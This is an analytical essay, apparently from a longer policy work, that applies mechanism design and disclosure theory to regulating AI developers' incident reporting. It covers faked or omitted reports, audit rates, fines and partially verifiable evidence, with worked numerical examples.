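For AI developers, this suggests basing the penalty for a harmful incident on the testing and monitoring records the developer held when it deployed the system. Developers would not have to register a risk type or sign a contract beforehand. The taxation principle led to a similar conclusion for rewards. Both results weaken the case for asking developers to sign up to different regimes. The case for graded terms still stands, because a single flat penalty or reward would not separate developers by type.

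The liability result does not apply to near misses, however, because they cause no damage and so never trigger the penalty. Near misses make up much of what a pooled-incident body wants to collect, so a regulator still needs to reward their disclosure or require developers to report them.

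## What goes wrong when reports cannot be fully checked

To learn about near misses, a regulator has to reward reports of events that often nobody outside the company saw. The running example avoided this difficulty by assuming that the regulator can verify disclosure depth perfectly. Without that assumption the menu fails, and how badly depends on what developers can misstate.

### Omission, padding and false description

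A developer may omit an incident or leave out part of what it knows. It may fabricate an incident or pad a report with material that only looks like analysis. It may also describe a real incident falsely, by blaming the wrong cause or understating the harm. Some witnesses are much better at exposing one of these problems than another.

| Failure | Developer's logs | Victims and deployers | Outside evaluators |
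|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Expose it if an outsider can search them | Expose it if they noticed the event | Expose it if the event left public traces |
| Fabrication or padding | Expose an invented event if nobody can alter them | Can deny that an event affected them | Can test whether the analysis holds up |
| False cause or severity | Show the order of events but may not settle the cause | Know the harm but seldom the cause | Can rerun the system to test the stated cause |

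Outsiders have already found activity missing from developers' disclosures. Transluce, an AI research organisation, built a dataset from public traces of agent activity that developers did not control. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), the dataset moved the date of the earliest known activity from May to March, two months before any incident that developers had disclosed, and possibly to November 2025. This does not prove that developers concealed the earlier activity. OpenAI has said that its review of petabytes of agent logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties. An outsider who finds an unreported incident usually cannot tell whether the developer hid it or had not yet found it.

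Companies that deploy a model can also provide useful evidence. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that they observe how a system performs in practice, so their records may reveal failures that the developer's evaluations did not anticipate. But deployers and victims can report little about a near miss that stayed within the developer's network.

To test a stated cause, an investigator may have to recreate the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports identify the exact model and system version and include runtime details such as random seeds. It also recommends that developers keep a change log for each new version, which can help show whether an update introduced the problem. For severe incidents, investigators may need access to the same version in the same environment. If the developer has deleted that version, a false account of the cause could be very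 hard to disprove.

Some false statements are honest mistakes, as OpenAI's early account of the Medicare breach may have been. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that initial reports ask only for suspected causes, and that developers mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. This protects a developer that guesses in good faith. It also makes lies easier to identify, because a developer that marked a false statement as known cannot later call it a guess.

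### How the menu collapses

Suppose the regulator publishes the best menu from the running example, 55.56 for depth 10 and 11.11 for depth 3.33, but cannot check what it receives. Suppose also that faking a report costs nothing, which is nearly true for a root-cause analysis because a language model can draft a plausible one in minutes. Both developers claim depth 10, deliver nothing of value and collect 55.56. The regulator expected to gain 33.33 per developer but loses 55.56 on each. It also learns nothing about their costs, because both chose the same contract.

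Faking also changes which developer is tempted to take the wrong contract. When the regulator can verify depth, it only has to worry about the low-cost developer taking the shallow contract, because the high-cost developer would lose 44.44 on the deep one. A high-cost developer that can fake a deep report avoids the cost of a real one, so it makes 55.56 on the deep contract, compared with nothing on an honest shallow one. The rent that the regulator added to the deep contract to keep low-cost developers from choosing the shallow one makes faking slightly more profitable.

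Single crossing no longer holds. It requires extra depth to cost the high-cost developer more, but faking an extra unit of depth costs both developers nothing, so any reward that attracts one also attracts the other.

The reversal changes the design of the contracts even if only some developers are willing to lie. Suppose that low-cost developers always report honestly, perhaps because their engineers would refuse to fake reports, while high-cost developers fake whatever pays. Under the original menu, the regulator would gain 44.44 from each honest report and lose 55.56 on each fake, an average loss of 5.56. It does better with a single contract that pays 12.5 for a depth of 5. At depth q, an extra unit of depth brings in 10 − q from the honest developer after paying its cost, but adds q to the payment that the faker collects, and the two are equal at q = 5. This contract halves the low-cost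 developer's depth, whereas the original menu reduced only the high-cost developer's depth.

Partial checks help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the regulator can verify everything up to depth 4, such as whether the logs are complete, but cannot judge the analysis beyond that. If it kept the original menu, both developers would deliver depth 4, claim depth 10 and collect 55.56. Under these conditions, the regulator's best menu sets depth 4 for the low-cost developer and 3.33 for the high-cost one.

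| What the regulator can rely on | Contracts | Low-cost developer delivers | High-cost developer delivers | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth is fully verifiable | Original menu | 10 | 3.33 | 33.33 |
| Depth is verifiable up to 4 | Best menu for this case | 4 | 3.33 | 24.33 |
| Depth is verifiable up to 4 | Original menu | 4 | 4 | −15.56 |
| Low-cost developers are honest | Best contract for this case | 5 | 0 | 12.5 |
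| Low-cost developers are honest | Original menu | 10 | 0 | −5.56 |
| Nothing | Original menu | 0 | 0 | −55.56 |

If the regulator can check reports only up to depth 4, it gets less from a menu than the 25 it could get from a single contract with full verification. Most of the menu's advantage came from the deep analysis that low-cost developers provide, which is the part of a report that a regulator is least able to judge. If the regulator cannot verify anything and cannot make faking expensive, for example through audits and fines, it should pay nothing for depth.

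### Why a developer might disclose without a reward

Economists call evidence hard if its owner can easily withhold it but cannot fake it. For example, a developer may be free to keep a tamper-proof log private but cannot produce one for an event that never happened. Under certain conditions, the owner of hard evidence will disclose all of it without a reward, because others would take silence as a sign that the evidence is unfavorable.

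In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

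Disclosure can spread through a process called unravelling. Suppose developers have provable safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers assume that any silent developer has the average score of all silent developers. If nobody disclosed, customers would assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 would disclose. The average among the rest would then be 25, so developers above 25 would disclose too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only the very worst had no reason to disclose.

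Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. If the buyer draws sensible conclusions from what the salesman reports, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. If incident data worked this way, a regulator would barely need a menu, because it could assume the worst about anything a developer held back.

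Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A regulator with the staff to read only three reports from a developer that had ten incidents should likewise expect the three mildest. It should assume that the other seven were at least as serious as the worst of the three, but it can do so only if it knows that there were ten incidents.

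Milgrom acknowledges that his main result assumes the buyer can verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Grossman assumes that checking a statement afterwards costs nothing. He shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when a product's quality is too expensive to describe or check, provided that everyone can see whether the product breaks down. Buyers then take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. Similarly, a developer that cannot prove its root-cause analysis could promise to pay if the same failure recurs, much like the deposit on a fix described earlier. This would work for a failure that victims notice, but a developer might be able to hide a repeated near miss.

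### When silence may be innocent

Unravelling stops when a developer might have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

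Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general solution, which is easy to apply to the safety scores. Suppose a share p of developers have no score because they never reviewed their logs, and they cannot prove that they have none. Customers expect these developers to be average, with a score of 50. A developer that knows its score is low can hide among them. If developers with scores below T stay silent, customers' estimate for a silent developer is a weighted average of 50 and T/2. The threshold settles where a developer with a score of exactly T gains nothing by disclosing, which means that the estimate equals T. Solving for the threshold gives

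T = 100√p / (1 + √p).

If a quarter of developers have no score, the disclosure threshold is 33.3. A third of the developers with scores stay silent, and half of all silent developers are hiding a score. If only one developer in a hundred has no score, the threshold falls to 9.1, but nine in ten silent developers are hiding a score. Even a small chance that a developer has no score lets the developers with the worst records withhold the information a regulator most needs.

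Disclosure costs also stop the unravelling, even if everyone knows that the developer has a score. Smith's lecture covers a model by Verrecchia (1983) in which disclosure has a fixed cost. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers whose scores are below twice that cost stay silent. A cost equivalent to 10 points, for example, silences those with scores below 20. Private compliance costs therefore reduce voluntary disclosure even when nobody can lie.

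Incident reporting is harder still, because the better-than-average developers are those that had no incident to report. Suppose 20 developers in 100 had an incident and all 100 stay silent. An outsider would put the chance that any one of them had an incident at one in five. A developer that discloses its incident raises that chance to certainty, so it has no reason to disclose. The other 80 would like to distinguish themselves but cannot easily prove that nothing happened. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can show the coin if he has it, but he cannot prove that he isn't hiding one if he doesn't.

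Treating silence as a bad sign is therefore most useful once people know that an incident has happened. After a victim announces a break-in, the developer can't use silence to imply that there was nothing to report, and a regulator can reasonably assume the worst about logs that the developer has but refuses to show. The regulator still has to allow for the possibility that the developer doesn't yet know the cause. Usually nobody announces a near miss inside a company, so the regulator may not know there is anything to ask about.

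In practice, companies disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith mentions research that finds this in managers' forecasts, and suggests that managers may fear lawsuits over late disclosure or want a reputation for candour. The models leave out both motives by assuming that managers care only about the short-term share price. Anthropic volunteered bad news when it reported its model's visa applications, although one case cannot show how often developers do so.

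### When developers can exaggerate only a little

Most incident data can be faked to some extent, but not completely. A developer with patchy logs might pass them off as fairly good ones but could not pretend to have a full record of everything its agents did. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled such limits by giving each type its own message set, the set of claims it can make, whereas the standard theory lets every type make every claim.

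Take three developers whose records of an incident are thin, partial and full. Each can exaggerate by one step:

| True records | Claims the developer can make |
|---|---|
| Thin | Thin or partial |
| Partial | Partial or full |
| Full | Full |

The regulator wants to grant safe harbour to developers with partial or full records and refuse it to those with thin ones. All three types of developer want safe harbour, and each can exaggerate its records by at most one level. If the regulator grants it to everyone who claims at least partial records, developers with thin records will claim partial ones and get it. If the regulator instead requires a claim of full records, developers with partial records will exaggerate and qualify, while those with thin records cannot. This second rule gives the regulator the result it wants, but it relies on developers with partial records lying.

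No honest scheme based on these claims could have achieved this, so the revelation principle fails. The structure comes from an example by Green and Laffont, which Strausz (2017) restates with payoffs in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*. In that version, every type values the better outcome at 5 more than the worse one, so the failure comes entirely from differences in what the types can claim rather than in what they want.

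Green and Laffont also found a condition that rules out such failures, called the nested range condition. If one type can claim to be another, it must also be able to make every claim the other can make. The example violates this condition because a developer with thin records can claim partial records, and one with partial records can claim full records, but one with thin records cannot claim full records. If it could, it too could have won safe harbour with the lie that worked for the developer with partial records. The regulator could then never have separated the two, so it would have lost nothing by insisting on honest reports.

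Whether the condition holds depends on the kind of misreporting. It holds when developers can only omit information, because a developer with full logs can show part of them or none, and one with partial logs can show less or none. *Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2008) describes workers who can prove their output by bringing it along. They can certify less than the true amount by leaving some behind, but they can't certify more. The condition also holds when developers can fabricate without limit, because every type can make every claim, although the regulator then has nothing to reward. It tends to fail when developers can exaggerate a little but not a lot, which is thenature of the problem a regulator with some technical staff and a limited budget is likely to face.

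Strausz argues that the failure depends on how one defines a contract. In Green and Laffont's model, the claim is also the evidence. Strausz separates the two, so a developer first states its type freely, and the contract then specifies an outcome and the evidence the developer must present. In the example, a developer that says its records are partial would have to pass the test for full records to get safe harbour. It can pass that test and the developer with thin records cannot, so every developer can state its type honestly. The revelation principle holds again with these contracts.

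A regulator should choose a test based on who can pass it, even if the test seems to demand more than the developers it wants to reward have. This approach also avoids having to invite false statements to a government agency, which could be a crime.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the revelation principle to settings where parties with partly verifiable information report and act over time. The principle holds if the possible reports stay within the limits on what each party can claim, and if the analysis allows for a party combining a false report with a hidden action. In incident reporting, for example, a developer might describe an incident as minor and also delete the logs that show otherwise.

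### Letting developers submit everything they have

Bull and Watson translate the nested range condition into a condition on documents, which they call evidentiary normality. Each type must have a package of evidence that proves as much as all its evidence could, meaning that any other type able to present this package can also present everything else the first type has. The condition holds whenever each party may submit any combination of the documents it possesses, because the package can then contain all of them. Kartik and Tercieux interpret normality as an absence of time limits on presenting evidence.

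The condition can fail if a regulator limits what developers submit. Suppose one developer has network logs, another has transcripts of what its agent did, and a third has both but may submit only one. All three want a reward. To get one, the third developer has to submit its logs if the regulator rewards developers that have logs, and its transcripts if the regulator rewards those that have transcripts. Neither document alone proves that it has both, and what a transcript reveals about it depends on which scheme is in force. The problem would disappear if the third developer could submit both.

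Short forms and tight deadlines, like those in the state laws, can create this problem, because a developer with several sources of evidence may have time to prepare only one. Amended reports, which California allows, help if developers can attach more evidence to them.

When a party can present only part of its evidence, the order in which the parties report can matter too. In another of Bull and Watson's examples, one party might tell either of two lies. A second party has evidence against both but can present only one piece. If they report at the same time, the second party doesn't know which lie to refute, and no set of rules gives the right result. If the first party must report first, the second can present the evidence that contradicts whichever lie it hears, so the first tells the truth. A regulator could use this by showing the developer's account to the victim before asking the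 victim for records. This works only if the victim knows what happened and has a reason to contradict a false account.

### Little Green Lies

In Green and Laffont's example, a lie merely makes a particular outcome possible. Munro (2016), in *Little Green Lies*, asks whether a regulator would want to tolerate lies in a menu like the running example's. In this model, a firm can lie about its cost, but the regulator can observe how much the firm delivers, so the menu does not collapse as it did when depth could not be checked.

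In Munro's model, a regulator pays firms to reduce pollution without knowing exactly what the reductions cost them. Its menu lists an amount of abatement and a payment for each cost that a firm might report. Each unit of abatement is worth the same to society but costs the firm more than the last, and the regulator raises its funds through taxes that do some economic damage. The regulator has some idea of each firm's costs. A firm with a shiny chimney and a new processing unit from a well-known supplier cannot plausibly claim the costs of a competitor with ageing equipment, though it might claim those of a firm whose equipment is slightly older than its own.

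With three types, each firm can report its true cost or the next higher one. This breaks the nested range condition because the lowest-cost firm can pose as the middle one, and the middle one as the highest-cost one, but the lowest-cost firm cannot pose as the highest-cost one.

A menu that gets every firm to report its cost truthfully must offer the middle-cost firm an attractive contract. The lowest-cost firm could take that contract too, so it earns a rent. The regulator can instead make the middle contract so poor that no firm wants it. The middle-cost firm then claims the highest cost and takes that type's contract. The lowest-cost firm cannot make that claim, so it accepts its own contract without a rent. The regulator avoids paying the rent but can no longer ask the middle-cost and highest-cost firms for different amounts of disclosure.

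Munro proves that with only two types this never helps, and the best menu is always truthful. With two types, there is no middle contract for the regulator to make worse. In the running example, if the low-cost developer can pass as a high-cost one, the original menu is still best and yields 33.33. If it cannot, the regulator can pay each developer its exact cost and get 37.5.

Adding a middle developer with θ = 1.5 to the running example shows the effect with three types. The types are equally common, and each can overstate its θ by at most 0.5. Depth is again fully verifiable.

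| | Truthful menu (q, t) | Menu that tolerates a lie (q, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with θ = 1 | 10, 59.03 | 10, 50 |
| Developer with θ = 1.5 | 5, 21.53 | 5, 25 |
| Developer with θ = 2 | 3.33, 11.11 | 5, 25 |
| Regulator's average payoff | 30.56 | 33.33 |

In the second menu, the developer with θ = 1.5 claims to have θ = 2 and makes a profit of 6.25. The lowest-cost developer would earn 12.5 from the same contract but cannot make that claim, so its own contract pays exactly its cost. The regulator therefore no longer has a reason to keep the shallow contract shallow, and the highest-cost developer discloses to depth 5 instead of 3.33. Tolerating the lie recovers half of the shortfall from the 36.11 the regulator would get if it knew everyone's cost.

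Tolerating the lie is not worthwhile when middle developers are common. If they made up eight in ten, with the rest split evenly, the menu that induces truthful reports would yield 31.4 and the one that allows the lie would yield 27.5. Munro likewise finds that a menu that allows lying does well when the middle type is rare and the lowest-cost type is common, because the regulator then saves a lot of rent and loses little by giving the middle type a less suitable contract.

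Munro's examples use a marginal benefit of 4 and a cost to society of 1.5 for each unit of public money. In the most detailed example, firms are split about equally among cost parameters of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. When firms can overstate their cost by only one step, Munro reports that the best dishonest scheme achieves 95.5 per cent of the welfare available with full information, compared with 75.8 per cent for the best truthful scheme. If firms cannot misstate their cost at all, the regulator achieves 100 per cent. If they can claim any higher cost, the message sets are nested and no scheme does better than the best truthful one.

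The truthful figure appears to be too low. Solving Munro's equations for these values reproduces the 95.5 per cent but gives about 91 per cent for the truthful scheme, so tolerating lies would gain roughly 4 percentage points instead of 20. Other examples report gains of 19 and even 65 per cent of full-information welfare. The 65 per cent gain is impossible, because half the firms in that example have the lowest cost, and a truthful scheme that dealt only with them and paid them their cost would already secure about three quarters of full-information welfare. Munro's main conclusion holds, because the dishonest scheme still does better in the detailed example, but the reported figures overstate the regulator's gain.

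Munro also shows that with many types, a scheme in which almost every firm lies can come close to the full-information result. Suppose costs rise in steps and each developer can overstate its cost by one step. The regulator matches each claimed cost with the contract suited to a developer whose cost is one step lower. A developer that exaggerates then gets the depth that suits it and a reward equal to its cost. If it told the truth, it would get a deeper contract priced for a developer with lower costs, and lose money. As the steps become smaller, the scheme's losses shrink towards zero. The scheme requires the regulator to know precisely how far developers can exaggerate. If some could overstate their costs by two steps, they could take contracts that paid more than their costs.

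That is a lot to require when nobody has measured developers' disclosure costs, let alone how well they can disguise them. A regulator needs to know less to use a truthful menu, which still works if the lowest-cost developer can pose as the highest-cost one. In the three-type example, if a regulator used the tolerant menu and wrongly assumed that such posing was impossible, the lowest-cost developer would switch to the shallow contract. The regulator's average payoff would then be 25, compared with 30.56 under the truthful menu.

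### Finding the best scheme

When the revelation principle holds, a regulator can ignore every scheme in which someone lies, so it has far fewer schemes to search. When the principle fails, the regulator has to work out how each type would misreport under every possible scheme. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, prove that finding the best scheme is then NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time as the number of types grows.

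The result holds even if there are only two outcomes and every type wants the same one, as with a safe harbour that the regulator either grants or refuses. With three types, there are only eight ways to assign the two outcomes to claims, few enough to check by hand, but with forty types there are about a trillion. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a particular scheme with many types may still be easy to design, but a regulator cannot count on it.

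In this setting the revelation principle holds exactly when the nested range condition does. Zhang and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best scheme that doesn't use lotteries when the principle holds and all types rank the outcomes the same way. If types rank the outcomes differently, finding such a scheme can be NP-hard even when the principle holds, though schemes that use lotteries remain easy to compute. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) describes a similar pattern across research on partial verification, where the best rules are generally easy to compute if the revelation principle holds and tend to be hard to compute if it doesn't.

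A regulator can partly control whether the possible lies are nested. They are nested if it lets developers submit every document they have and add more later, and relies on records that developers can withhold but not embellish. It then need only consider honest menus. Tamper-resistant logs help even if nobody reads most of them, because they leave developers able to omit information but not exaggerate it. The regulator still has to find out what developers have left out.

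## Audits, penalties and the cost of falsifying a report

A regulator can make faking unprofitable by auditing only some reports at random, as long as a developer it catches loses enough. When the regulator in the running example could verify nothing, both developers claimed depth 10, delivered nothing and collected 55.56. Suppose it now audits a share p of the reports that claim depth 10. An audit always exposes a fake, and the developer then forfeits the reward and pays a fine of 100.

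### The audit rate that stops faking

A high-cost developer that fakes a deep report gains 55.56 with probability 1 − p and loses 100 with probability p. If it were honest, it would take the shallow contract and make no profit. Faking stops paying when

(1 − p) × 55.56 = 100p,

which gives p = 55.56/155.56, or about 36 per cent. The low-cost developer would give up an honest profit of 5.56 by faking, so an audit rate of about 32 per cent deters it. The regulator can't tell the two apart and has to use the higher rate. Delivering half a report and faking the rest would not help either developer, because an audit would expose the shortfall just the same.

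| Fine for a faked deep report | Audit rate that deters the high-cost developer | Audit rate that deters the low-cost developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 36% | 32% |
| 500 | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Without a fine, a high-cost developer caught faking a deep report loses only the reward it did not earn, so the regulator would have to audit every deep report. Shallow reports need audits too, since a developer could fake one to collect the reward of 11.11. With a fine of 100, auditing a tenth of shallow reports is enough to deter this.

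More generally, a developer caught lying must lose at least its gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. A high-cost developer gains 55.56 by faking a deep report. If the regulator detects one fake in ten, the loss must be at least 555.6, which combines the forfeited reward with a fine of 500.

The audit rate in the example could fall from 36 to 24 per cent if victims or outside evaluators would expose 15 per cent of fake reports without an audit. But auditing filed reports does not uncover incidents that developers never report. To find those, the regulator has to search the logs of developers that filed nothing, which is a much larger job than checking a document.

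### What a cap on penalties does

Fines have limits, because legislatures cap them and a developer can't pay more than it has. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out the fewest audits that keep people honest when nobody can lose more than a fixed amount, ξ. Their example is a home exam that students mark themselves. The teacher can call some students in to retake it, and must never give an honest student less than they deserve. The best policy gives everyone at least a grade of γ with no questions asked, and audits a student who claims a higher score t with probability

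(t − γ)/(t + ξ).

This formula reproduces every figure in the table if t is the reward for a deep report, ξ is the fine, and γ is the profit the developer could make honestly.

The guaranteed grade reduces the number of audits needed because people who already have γ gain less from lying. Meir and colleagues illustrate this with American income data and an authority whose maximum penalty is a tax cheat's whole income. It would have to audit 30 per cent of taxpayers to charge everyone the right amount. If it capped everyone's tax at 25 per cent of income, it would lose a little revenue but need to audit only 14.6 per cent. A guaranteed payment is less attractive for incident data, since it would go to developers that had disclosed nothing, and high-cost developers might well take it instead of disclosing.

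A cap on penalties also limits how finely a regulator can distinguish between candidates when its reward is a single prize, such as a government contract. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2014), in *Mechanism Design with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Punishments*, consider an employer that learns an applicant's quality only after hiring and can then do little more than fire them. If a dishonest applicant keeps half the value of the job before losing it, the employer has to give honest weak applicants at least half the chance it gives the strongest, or they will lie. When the penalty is a constant share of the job's value, the best rule treats all applicants above a high threshold alike, and does the same for all those below a low threshold. With enough applicants, the two thresholds meet, and the rule distinguishes only between applicants above and below a single threshold.

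### Which reports to audit

Economists call this problem costly state verification, after *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In the basic model, a firm knows what its project earned, but an investor can find out only if someone pays for an audit. The two sides agree in advance which reported results will trigger an audit and what the firm will pay in each case. The payment must be the same for all results that don't trigger an audit, because otherwise the firm would always report whichever of them required the smallest payment. The best contract resembles a bond. The firm pays a fixed sum unless it reports earning too little to cover it, in which case it is audited and pays less.

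The audits therefore fall on claims that benefit the claimant. These are claims of poor earnings in the bond, a large loss in an insurance policy, and great depth in a disclosure menu. A regulator that never audited some group of reports would have to pay the same for all of them, however detailed they looked.

Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule about which reports to verify, and regarded this as a serious criticism of the fixed rule. In the running example, if each audit costs the regulator 10, auditing every report reduces its average payoff from 33.33 to 23.33. Randomly auditing 36 per cent of deep reports and 10 per cent of shallow ones deters faking just as well and leaves the regulator with 31.05. Any further audits would cost money without changing what developers do.

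Auditing also makes larger rewards more expensive, because they give developers more reason to falsify reports and so require more audits. If each audit costs 10, the regulator does best by lowering the two disclosure depths slightly, from 10 to 9.58 and from 3.33 to 3.12. Even the low-cost developer then discloses less than it would if the regulator knew its cost. The change gains the regulator only 0.08, so the original menu is close enough.

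A regulator that cannot impose fines can instead pay more for reports that survive an audit. Suppose it audits a fifth of deep reports, pays 277.8 for each one it finds genuine and pays nothing for the rest. An honest developer's expected payment is still 55.56, and a faker's is zero. With a fine of 100 available, the regulator could pay 25 for an unaudited report and 177.8 for a verified one. Later research on tax audits supports both random selection and rewards for people whose reports prove true. Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, found a similar feature in insurance contracts. Under one standard assumption about attitudes to risk, the best contract covers a verified claim more fully than an unverified one.

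The drawback is that an honest developer's income now depends on a random draw. A large company might not care, but a small one could spend 50 on a root-cause analysis and receive nothing for it.

### When there are too few auditors

Few people can judge a root-cause analysis of a frontier model, so the regulator may be limited to a fixed number of audits. Suppose it can audit only a fifth of all reports and cannot fine more than 100. If it spreads the audits evenly, any reward above 25 attracts fakers. The best menu then pays 25 for depth 6.48 and 7.97 for depth 2.82, with an average payoff of 30.05 before audit costs. If the regulator instead audits 32 per cent of deep reports and 8 per cent of shallow ones, it does the same number of audits on average but can ask for depths of 9.23 and 2.95. This raises the average payoff to 33.08, which recovers nearly all of the payoff that would otherwise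 be lost to the shortage of auditors.

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a stricter limit, where a principal divides a resource among several agents but can audit only a set number of them. In their solution, the principal also randomly audits agents that report above a cutoff and somewhat distorts what each agent receives.

Higher pay can sometimes replace inspections. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a principal paying agents who may secretly skip a costly safety step. An agent loses its pay if an inspector catches it skipping the step or if something goes wrong. Suppose the step costs 10 and skipping it causes visible harm 5 per cent of the time. An agent earning 50 will take the step if the chance of inspection is at least 16 per cent. If the agent earns 100, a chance of about 5 per cent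 is enough, because it has more to lose.

In a disclosure menu, increasing the deep reward makes faking easier to deter for only one of the developers. When the reward rises from 55.56 to 75, the audit rate needed to deter the low-cost developer falls from 32 to 29 per cent. The high-cost developer would never earn that reward honestly, so the increase only makes faking more tempting, and the audit rate needed to deter that developer rises from 36 to 43 per cent.

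Fallah and Jordan also found that a principal with a tight budget may leave agents uninspected simply because they are expensive to inspect. Agents could exploit this by making themselves harder to monitor. An AI developer with disorganised logs might escape audits this way, which is another reason to set rules on what developers must record.

### Tests that a liar sometimes passes

All the calculations so far assume that an audit exposes every fake. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a principal asks an agent for its type, chooses a pass-fail test based on the answer, sees the result, and decides what the agent gets. Each type has its own probability of passing each test. Testing is free, and any agent can fail on purpose.

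That last assumption matters a lot for incident data. A regulator can't confirm that a developer has poor logs by asking for good ones, because a developer with excellent logs could withhold them. A claim of high costs based on a pending lawsuit is easier to check, because a developer that hasn't been sued has no court papers to show.

The authentication rate is the probability that an agent of one type passes as another. This rate depends on which test the principal uses for each claim, though earlier researchers often took it as given. Ball and Kattwinkel therefore begin with the tests and ask when the principal can settle on one test per type, whatever the principal's goal.

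A regulator can rank tests by how well they separate a given type of developer from all the others. Suppose it can check a stated cause by rerunning the system or by interviewing engineers. A developer with a genuine analysis passes the rerun 90 per cent of the time and the interview 60 per cent of the time, while a faker passes them 30 and 40 per cent of the time. If the regulator used the rerun and accepted only two thirds of the passes, chosen at random, genuine developers would succeed 60 per cent of the time, as in the interview, but fakers only 20 per cent of the time. The rerun can therefore replace the interview in any scheme. If each type has a test that can replace all the others in this way, one test per type is enough. Otherwise, using one test per type will fail for some goals.

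When honest agents always pass, the regulator can check a simple condition on any three types, A, B and C. A's chance of passing as C must be at least A's chance of passing as B times B's chance of passing as C. If every chance is either 0 or 1, this is Green and Laffont's nested range condition. If the condition fails, the regulator may have to use different tests for different goals, or pick the test at random so that a faker prepared for one may face another.

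### How better tests reduce the rent

Now suppose that depth is fully verifiable again and the tests check what developers claim about their costs. A developer that fails gets no contract and pays no fine. In the two-type example, let α be the probability that a low-cost developer passes as a high-cost one. Posing as a high-cost developer now succeeds only some of the time, so the rent is α times what it would earn on the shallow contract. The best shallow depth becomes

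q₂ = 10/(2 + α).

When α = 1, the test is useless and the depth stays at 3.33. When α = 0, the depth is 5, which is what the regulator would choose if it knew the developer's cost. When α = 0.5, so that the low-cost developer passes half the time, the depth is 4, the rent falls from 5.56 to 4, and the regulator's average payoff rises from 33.33 to 35.

With many types, the tests reduce the allowance for rent in the virtual cost. Ball and Kattwinkel derive the equivalent for a seller who tests buyers, and note that the same model describes a buyer who tests suppliers' costs. Each lower-cost developer now counts towards the allowance only in proportion to its chance of passing. They mainly use a rate that declines exponentially as the lie grows, e^(−λd), where d is the gap between the true and claimed types and λ measures the precision of the test. With θ spread evenly from 1 to 2, the virtual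 cost is

θ + (1 − e^(−λ(θ − 1)))/λ.

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the familiar 2θ − 1. As λ grows without limit, it approaches θ, and the rent disappears.

| Precision of the test (λ) | Chance that θ = 1 passes as θ = 2 | Depth at θ = 2 | Profit at θ = 1 | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 3.33 | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 3.80 | 13.1 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.55 | 6.5 | 31.5 |
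| Perfect | 0% | 5.00 | 0 | 34.7 |

At λ = 5, the lowest-cost developer has almost no chance of passing as the highest-cost one, yet it still makes a profit of 6.5. A developer that overstates its θ by only 0.1 still passes 61 per cent of the time. To eliminate the rent, a regulator would have to distinguish developers with very similar costs, and it is hard to imagine a test of legal exposure precise enough to do that.

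In the model, an imperfect test would be nearly as good as a perfect one if the regulator could punish a failed test as severely as it liked. Ball and Kattwinkel rule out such penalties by letting agents leave after the result, which seems to fit a voluntary scheme.

### When faking takes effort

Fabricating months of consistent logs takes much more work than faking a short text. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study insurance for a risk-averse person who has an uncertain income and can misreport it at a cost. For many types of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents all falsification sets the same payment for all low incomes. Above some point, the payment changes with reported income, but by less than one unit for each unit of income. Keeping the payment fairly flat reduces the gain from misreporting.

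Rewards for disclosure need to rise more slowly with claimed depth for the same reason. Suppose the regulator pays a fixed rate for each unit of depth a developer claims, and exaggerating by e units costs the developer 2e². The first bit of exaggeration costs almost nothing, so any positive rate will produce some. At a rate of 5, which was the best fixed rate when depth was verifiable, each developer would exaggerate by 1.25 units. The best rate is now 3.75, which reduces exaggeration to 0.94 units. The developers deliver depths of 3.75 and 1.88, and the regulator's average payoff is 14.06, compared with 18.75 when nobody could exaggerate. The regulator could stop exaggeration only by paying nothing for depth, and it would then get no disclosure, so it is better off tolerating some exaggeration and allowing for it when reading the reports.

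Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract may involve some falsification, though never at the highest incomes. A regulator might even want to induce some. In models of costly lying, such as the one Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare published in 1995, the cost of a false report depends on both the claim and the truth, so a demanding standard of proof can be more expensive for one type than for another.

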